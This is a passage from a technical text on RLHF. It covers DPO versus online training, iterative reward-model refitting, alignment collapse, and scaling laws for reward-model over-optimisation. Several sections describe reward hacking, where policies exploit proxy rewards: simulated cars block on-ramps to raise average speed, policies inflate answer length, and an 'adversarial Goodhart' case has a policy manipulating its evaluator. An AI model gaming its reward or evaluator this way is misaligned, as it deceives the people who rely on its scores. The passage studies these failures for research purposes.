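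Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee at all. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy produces A and B but never C. With β = 0.1, suppose DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01. This multiplies the probability of each by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90, and the missing 10% goes to C. The gap between the rewards of A and B is still exactly right, so the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the policy now produces C one time in ten, although no label ever involved it, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite. (A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large.)

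Online RLHF prevents this because its objective contains the KL penalty for the policy's own responses. The trained policy does at least as well on that objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the penalty can't cost more than the largest possible gain in average score:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R$$

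With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. The guarantee requires bounded scores, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them. It also requires $C_{\text{partial}}$ to be reasonably small, and Song and colleagues point out that a bounded KL divergence doesn't ensure this. Their formula allows the ratio to reach $e^{200}$ at a divergence of 20 for a response that the new policy produces 10% of the time.

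### Why the KL term needs fresh samples

The KL divergence in RLHF averages log probability ratios over responses sampled from the current policy. The DPO loss uses the same ratios, but only for recorded responses, so it doesn't measure probability that moves to other responses. Sampling from the current policy reveals this movement, and the samples don't need labels or scores.

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss. They tested it on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge.

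| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and produced better summaries. But its win rate was still lower than PPO's, so the KL term explains only part of online RL's advantage.

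Another part may come from having a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit reward models, the kind DPO learns, are less robust to changes in wording than explicit ones. In a mathematics experiment, both kinds picked the better response about 97% of the time on familiar data. When the wording changed, the explicit model's accuracy fell to 92% and the implicit model's to 52%, barely better than chance. A policy that drifts during training also changes its wording, so this weakness matters even when the prompts stay the same.

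New responses can help even without extra labels or prompts. In Li and colleagues' synthetic bandit, DPO had a shortfall of 0.44, compared with 0.32 when a reward model fitted to the same labels scored new responses.

### Online and offline training with the same labels

It isn't obvious that online training should perform better when both methods start from the same labels, because a fixed reward model's scores add no new information about what raters prefer.

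*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled every pair in place of the raters. The offline method trained a policy directly on these labels. The online method first used them to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled pairs from the current policy. Both methods used the IPO (identity preference optimisation) loss, which resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

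Online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tuned the offline method more extensively, so insufficient tuning doesn't explain its lower win rates.

They then tested whether online training benefits simply from seeing a wider range of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. In the original order, this data would reproduce the online run exactly. Shuffling keeps the same responses and labels, but the policy no longer trains on pairs it has just generated. On three of the datasets, the shuffled data hardly improved offline training. On the general chat data, from Chatbot Arena, offline training with the shuffled data came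 much closer to the online result.

Online training's advantage seems to depend on each batch reflecting what the policy currently does. Coverage alone doesn't explain it, and neither does better control of KL divergence, since online training also did better at equal divergence. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data mildly, performance didn't change, but it fell sharply when they shuffled more thoroughly. The mild shuffling result is encouraging for training systems that use slightly stale rollouts, although the test covered only small models and one type of loss.

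Better responses in the dataset didn't solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs with the final online policies, which had high win rates, and relabelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting policy only slightly. Generating pairs with a policy close to the one about to be trained did help.

They also measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward ranked the original pairs. Offline policies reached 60–70%, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, even though they wrote better responses. Accuracy in ranking old responses is therefore a poor predictor of how well a policy writes new ones. The proxy preference model was more accurate than either type of policy, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the labelled data. This is the covariate shift that Ackermann and colleagues try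 to correct, so online training reduces the disadvantages of old data but does not remove them.

### The case for offline training

Offline training can still be the better choice. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat PPO by 17.5 points with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and beat GRPO by 5.4 points with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. These were single runs, and PPO scored worse with the 2.8-billion-parameter model than with the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests something went wrong in that run. Still, the results show that online RL isn't always better, particularly when there is little time to tune it. DPO also did better than the online methods when labels were scarce, perhaps because a reward model fitted to few labels gives poor guidance on new responses.

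The theory also supports offline training if the data have global coverage, because DPO's shortfall then disappears as its reward error shrinks. The reference policy needn't produce every good response if the model can generalise correctly. Song and colleagues prove this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In their example, the best response never appears in the data, but the recorded responses contain enough information about its features for DPO to raise that response's probability.

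In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training, especially with offline methods. This can happen because DPO and IPO depend only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so they can lower both as long as the rejected response's falls further. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. Some of these will be better than anything in the dataset if the model generalises well, but they may be much worse if it doesn't.

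Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, try to control where the probability goes by giving each recorded response its own target. Their method, QRPO, needs a numerical reward for each response, from a reward model or a program. It replaces this reward with a quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normaliser that DPO has to cancel has a simple formula:

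$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

With β = 0.1, a response that scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's responses should become 3.7 times as likely, while a median response should fall to about 7% of its original probability. A good response therefore gains probability even if it is paired with a better one.

On LeetCode programming problems, the starting model passed 20.9% of tests on average. DPO raised this to 30.2% and QRPO to 32.7%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with other methods that can train offline, so their results show that better use of offline data helps, but not that it can replace online RL.

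### From training prompts to deployed use

The prompts in RLHF stay the same as the policy improves, but change once people start to use the model. A dataset of essay questions and short coding tasks may contain few requests to interpret a medical report or settle an argument between friends. For those requests, the policy relies on whatever it learned from other prompts, including the reward model's mistakes.

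In one of Li and colleagues' bandit experiments, DPO's choices were close to optimal near the labelled prompts but less so farther from them. Policies trained on new responses, including responses to unlabelled prompts, generally did better there. Training on new responses helps only if the reward model that scores them generalises better than the policy does.

Importance weighting is harder to use for a shift in prompts. Developers can calculate the probability of each response under the old and new policies, but not the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. They can still weight broad categories. If coding makes up 10% of the training prompts and 40% of actual use, they can give each coding prompt a weight of four. Weighting can't make up for a category that is missing from the data.

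Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much accuracy a reward model can lose on unfamiliar data. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training reward models on one dataset and testing them on the others in the same category. Their main experiments concern *weak-to-strong* training, in which a smaller model trained on the original labels produces new labels for a larger one.

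On the dataset that supplied the training pairs, the larger model trained on the smaller model's labels was on average 1.0 percentage point less accurate than one trained on the original labels. On other datasets, it was 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on those datasets' own original labels. The smaller model's labels accounted for only about 1.2 of these points. The other 5.2 remained when the larger model trained on the original labels from the first dataset, so they reflect the change of dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions to raters, and Le and colleagues don't separate the effects of these differences.

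Penalising changes to the reward model's internal representations during training reduced the gap on other datasets to 5.5 points. The penalty keeps more of what the model learned in pretraining, much as the KL penalty does for a policy. But it didn't help everywhere. A Qwen model trained this way on one helpfulness dataset was 2.6 points less accurate on another than the smaller model that had labelled its data.

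The losses can be much larger when the subject changes completely. In the mathematics experiment from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accuracy on other domains was 56% for the explicit reward model and 52% for the implicit one. High accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model will judge other requests. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, takes about 70% of its prompts from previously unseen human requests, which keeps them separate from the prompts in benchmarks for the trained policies.

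The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for distribution shift during online RL and after deployment. Warning signs include changes in the distribution of scores, growing disagreement between evaluators, and responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also advises testing the trained policy with measures other than the reward model used to train it.

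## Collecting new preference labels during training

*Iterative RLHF* collects new preference labels during training, including judgements of responses that no rater had seen before, which reweighting old labels can't supply. In each round, the current policy generates responses, raters or a model judge compare them, and the developers refit the reward model with the new labels and train the policy against it.

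In the earlier answer-length example, the reward model learned from the first labels that longer is better, and the policy moved to 500 words. In a second round, labelers would compare answers of 400 and 500 words and prefer the shorter ones. As with the thermostat's transition model, exploiting the error produces the data that can correct it. This brings RLHF closer to standard RL, where the environment always gives feedback on the policy's current behavior.

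The correction can still go wrong. If the developers refit that reward model, which can only add a fixed amount per word, to the newest labels alone, its slope flips from +3 to −3 points per 100 words. The policy returns to 100-word answers and the cycle starts again. Fitting equal numbers of both kinds of label gives a slope of zero, so length no longer affects the score. Now let the score be $a\ell + b\ell^2$, where ℓ is the length in hundreds of words. With unlimited labels, the two rounds give

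$$a + 3b = 3, \qquad a + 9b = -3$$

so $a = 6$ and $b = -1$. This curve peaks at 300 words, as the true reward does, although no label involved a 300-word answer. Here the reward model needs both enough flexibility and the labels from both rounds.

Iterative RLHF still gets corrections much later than standard RL does. In standard RL, the environment returns a true reward for every rollout, whereas a reward model stays fixed between refits. Lambert's example of a data contract has weekly batches for six weeks, which allows at most six refits. If a team spread them evenly over 400 training steps, the policy could exploit the same reward model errors for about 67 steps at a time.

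### Labels throughout training in Atari and robotics

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a nearly continuous version of this loop to train policies for simulated robots and Atari games without access to the true rewards. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the environment and learned from the reward model's predictions. A program picked pairs of one- to two-second video clips and sent them to human contractors. The reward model trained on the contractors' answers. A contractor could choose either clip, call a tie or skip the pair, and usually took three to five seconds to respond.

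The reward model scored each step of a clip, and the clip's total score went into the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

For Atari, they collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy before training began. After $T$ frames of training, further labels arrived at a rate roughly proportional to

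$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

The labeling rate halved after 5 million frames and fell to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. The early labels gave the policy a usable reward from the start, and the later ones covered states the policy reached only after it had improved. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight.

With 700 human labels per task, the robot policies nearly matched standard RL with the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 labels per game, were mixed. The Qbert policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The policy for Enduro, a racing game, beat standard RL because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game's score counts only completed overtakes. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

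Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of labels matters by collecting them all at the start in one set of runs. A program chose the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no human error, but performance was still poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Clips from an untrained policy show little competent play, so the reward model had learned only part of the true reward.

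This experiment is a harsher test than ordinary RLHF with a fixed set of labels. The policies started from random behaviour, so there was no useful reference policy and no KL penalty to keep them near one. A fine-tuned language model already writes reasonable responses, and its reward model starts from a pretrained network that may generalise better. The experiment is good evidence that a policy needs new labels when its behaviour changes completely, but it provides little evidence about how often a language model needs them.

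Continuous labelling also caused practical problems. A policy can explore too little when its rewards change during training, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the bonus for random behaviour on the robot tasks. Contractors worked at uneven rates, and progress on the Hopper robot became irregular when one departed from the schedule. The labels were cheap, as about 5,000 took five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computation. However, these labels were for short clips, and comparing two long answers to a technical question takes far longer.

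### Human and model judges for language models

Developers of language models usually collect new preference labels in separate rounds. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini as systems whose developers periodically refit the reward model on responses from the current policy.

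A model judge, such as the preference model in the XPO experiments, removes most of the wait for labels, but it usually stays fixed too. Its new labels can correct the reward model where the two disagree, but they also pass the judge's mistakes to the reward model at every refit. Human raters can also make the same mistake in every round, and more of their labels then make the reward model more confident in that mistake.

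### The leader–follower game

Refitting creates a new problem, because the policy now influences the data that will train its own reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ. The follower is the reward model, whose parameters φ are refitted to the leader's responses. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the best fit to those responses, the leader's full objective is

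$$F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

where $J$ is the average score minus the KL penalty. A change in the policy affects this objective in two ways:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{policy term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

The policy term measures how the average score changes if the reward model stays fixed. The steering term measures how the policy's new responses would change the scores by altering the reward model at the next refit. PPO and similar algorithms use only the policy term.

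Suppose the reward model gives a response 6 points, but the response's true reward is 2. The policy term favours the response because of its high score. But refitting the reward model with accurate labels should lower the score towards 2, and the steering term accounts for this drop.

The effect is exact in a simple case. Suppose the follower learns from numerical ratings by minimising squared error, and can add any constant to all its scores. Its errors on the policy's responses then average zero at the best fit, so

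$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_{\phi^*}(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[U(x,y)\right]$$

where $U$ is the true reward. A policy that maximises $F$ therefore maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is too simple to score every response correctly. Preference labels leave the average score undetermined, so this argument doesn't carry over directly. Gauthier and colleagues do derive a similar steering term for the Bradley–Terry model.

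They use *alignment collapse* for the failure that can occur when training omits the steering term. The policy moves towards overrated responses, and by the time a refit corrects their scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated ones. Repeated refitting then never leads to the policy that the full objective favours.

Their simplest example has a reward model that can't recover at all. An action consists of 50 numbers, of which only the first three are useful. The true reward peaks at 10 when those three equal 2 and the other 47 equal 0. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50 numbers, and its starting weights contain small random errors. In an idealised version of the loop, the policy finds the best action under the current weights $w$ in every round. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ on the size of an action $y$, that action is

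$$y = \frac{w}{\beta}$$

The policy's action always points in the same direction as the weights $w$. Refitting therefore changes the length of $w$ but not its direction, and the errors in the 47 useless weights keep their original proportions. For typical starting weights in this setup, the best action in that direction earns about 6 points out of 10, but the process overshoots it and settles at about 4. Every label is correct, but the policy never tries an action that would show which weights are wrong. More varied actions would reveal them.

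### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to each response's score. The exact term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row for each parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. A simplified version for numerical ratings is

$$r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\left\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\right\|^2$$

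where γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how strongly training on the response would change its own score. If γ times this factor is 0.5, the response with a score of 6 and a true reward of 2 drops to 4. A response correctly scored at 5 stays at 5 and now ranks higher.

This version needs the true reward of every response, and anyone who had those rewards could train on them directly. A more practical version, called *lookahead*, compares the reward model's scores before and after its latest update. If a response's score fell, the model was probably overrating it before the update.

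Gauthier and colleagues tested the version with access to true rewards on a second artificial task, using a neural network as the reward model. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary iterative training first approached the best action and then drifted away, while FPO converged close to it.

Simpler changes than FPO also largely eliminated the collapse. Either using a network with 256 units per layer or keeping every past sample was enough, but a buffer of 500 samples didn't reliably help. These results suggest that refitting works best when the reward model can represent the true reward or when old data remain in the training set. The 3,000-label window in the Atari experiments gave new labels more weight but risked losing what the reward model had learned from earlier ones.

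The theory also assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, or curved like a bowl, so that the best fit is unique and shifts smoothly as the policy changes. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during training of the small network, and it failed at every one. The simplified correction still changed the policy in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means the same direction). The approximation may therefore be useful in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover even this small network.

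The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short responses to one prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the FPO correction. A judge then compared that response with a reference response, and the result updated the reward model's output layer. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

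| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the judge's preferences, against no correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against no correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the judge's preferences, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The large gain comes from the version that queries the judge about every candidate. The lookahead version's advantage is small and, with one training run per method, could be due to variation between runs.

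The choice of judge further weakens the evidence. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model and rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text. A correction based on these ratings favours responses that the starting model was already likely to produce. FPO may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to the starting model, much as a KL penalty would. The experiment does not include a comparison with the starting model or with a policy trained against a frozen reward model, either of which would help to separate these explanations.

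### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting new preference labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. These change as the policy changes, so they carry information about its drift that the text alone may not.

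An added attention layer combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response, giving the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M trains only this layer and the output layer, which takes much less time and memory than refitting the whole network. It makes the training pairs from the reward model's own scores, labeling the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. Late in training, responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, so a second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

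The table compares reward models used with GRPO. The chat results are AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Trained further on existing preference pairs before RL | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Output layer refitted on its own labels | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

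R2M did best on both tasks. Refitting the output layer alone helped slightly on chat but lowered the summarisation result by eight points. Self-labelling may not be the only cause of that drop, since further training on existing preference pairs lowered the summarisation result by about as much.

The hidden states seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise in a similar experiment with another RL algorithm, the chat win rate fell from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% achieved with a frozen reward model.

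Training a reward model on its own labels can still entrench its errors. If the model scores a flattering answer at 2 and a more accurate one at 1, R2M labels the flattering answer as preferred, and training widens the gap. A careful rater would have reversed the label. Self-labelling can improve a reward model whose rankings are mostly right by making its scores more consistent, but it adds no outside evidence to correct systematic mistakes.

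Huang and colleagues report that R2M raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment. Those pairs come from the UltraFeedback dataset rather than from the trained policy, so the gain doesn't show that R2M scores the policy's new responses more accurately.

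## Over-optimising a reward model

Even if developers refit a reward model often, the policy trains against a fixed version between refits. The true reward usually rises at first, levels off and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected proxy reward and $J_2$ its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

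$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns one point under both rewards, while cleaning the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and 1.8 true points.

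Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if moving from one policy to another could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that, among all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Language models sample their responses, so almost every reward model is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since training may not make such a move even when one exists. Over-optimisation occurs when training on a learned proxy does make it.

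Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a narrower definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the fine-tuned model in RLHF. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, the proxy is average traffic speed, which normally correlates with short journeys. The trained policy makes its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Under this definition, training on the negative of the true reward isn't hacking, because the negative isn't a reasonable proxy.

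Researchers also disagree about whether exploiting a badly fitted reward model is hacking. Some reserve the word for fooling the people or sensors that judge the outcome, and attribute errors in the reward model to a shortage of data. Others treat the reward model as the reward because training maximises its score, so they count exploiting its errors as hacking. The remedy matters more than the term, since more labels can correct a poor fit but don't help if the raters themselves are fooled.

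### The gold-model experiment

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, excluding two smaller ones that did little better than chance. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and measured the gold score along the way.

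The results follow simple curves when plotted against the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. If the starting policy's average gold score is zero, the fitted laws are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

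where α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The two methods have different values of α and β, and this β isn't the coefficient of the KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit is weak evidence on its own. The best-of-n law has stronger support, because they chose it from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL law can't hold for very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite at zero.

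Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks, which satisfy $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ for RL.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

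The gain over the starting model falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for RL. Between the peak and that point, the policy is over-optimised but still better than the starting model, so it isn't yet reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

In the RL runs, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. Small changes in β can greatly change the peak gold reward and where it occurs. For example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 0.74 at a KL divergence of 55. Reducing β to 0.09 raises the peak to 0.93 and moves it to a divergence of 106.

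These are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 said that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles, and it had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model can be wrong too, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

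### Labels, policy size and the KL penalty

Training reward models on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on new pairs. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

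Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. This suggests that larger policies don't find the reward model's errors faster, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Best-of-n picks among responses that the starting policy already writes, whereas each RL update builds on the previous one. An RL policy can also move away from the starting policy in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold reward. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When gold reward is plotted against proxy score, the two methods look much more alike, although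 RL reaches a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it fits the experiments of Coste and colleagues, in which a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation of a single reward model also removed much of the gain.

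### Four ways a proxy fails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using an existing classification of four mechanisms behind this effect.

**Regressional** Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with a proxy score of $c$, the average true reward is

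$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X + Z = c\right] = c\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true reward. The fraction is always positive, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

Independent noise of other shapes can produce a dip in average quality, but it can't take the average below its starting point when selection depends only on the proxy score. A better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any score threshold, so the responses that pass are at least as good on average as the original ones. If a policy ends up worse than its starting model, the proxy's errors must therefore depend on what the responses are like.

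Extremal Goodhart produces such errors when the policy moves to responses unlike those in the labelled data, where the proxy's relation to quality weakens or reverses. This happened in the earlier example, when covariate shift drove answers to 500 words. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to this mechanism, and interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as a sign of greater robustness.

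In **causal** Goodhart, the proxy tracks something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then add words without adding information. In these experiments, the effect would look like noise, with the proxy score rising faster than the gold score.

**Adversarial** Goodhart means that the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws may break down for more capable models. The experiments didn't isolate any of the four mechanisms, so matching them to α and β is an interpretation.

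The RL law also gives a prediction for iterative RLHF. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then the final gold reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and $d = 10$, the predicted gain is 0.70 with one round and 2.08 with four. New labels reduce only the loss in the β term, so the prediction includes no reduction in regressional Goodhart. The calculation also assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The alignment collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe would violate the second assumption. The law also overstates the gain from very short rounds because its slope is infinite at zero.

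### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs with DPO, which trains no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between two responses once it exceeds a margin. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

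Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, just as the gold scores had. With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was the least affected and showed little or no over-optimisation at the largest size. The RL law fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well, so these data don't show which of the two formulas is better.

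Larger models over-optimised less here, although policy size had made little difference in the gold-model experiment. This is probably because a DPO policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model, which helped in Gao and colleagues' runs.

One cause is that offline losses, as noted earlier, don't control how much probability moves to responses outside the training data. Rafailov and colleagues showed this by training a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods made both sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to some outside the data.

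Length is the best-known feature for a policy to exploit. Preference datasets tend to favour longer responses, and earlier work found that DPO models' responses keep getting longer after their win rate stops improving. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward. Length predicted reward better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and better when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features.

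Penalising length changed the win rate available at each divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and this pattern may even have become worse. At small divergences, the penalised 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse than the same model without the penalty. Length is therefore only one of several features that a policy can exploit.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

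$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound concerns the KL budget. A general inequality limits how much a change of policy can raise an average, given its KL divergence. For normal rewards, it states that for every $t > 0$

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

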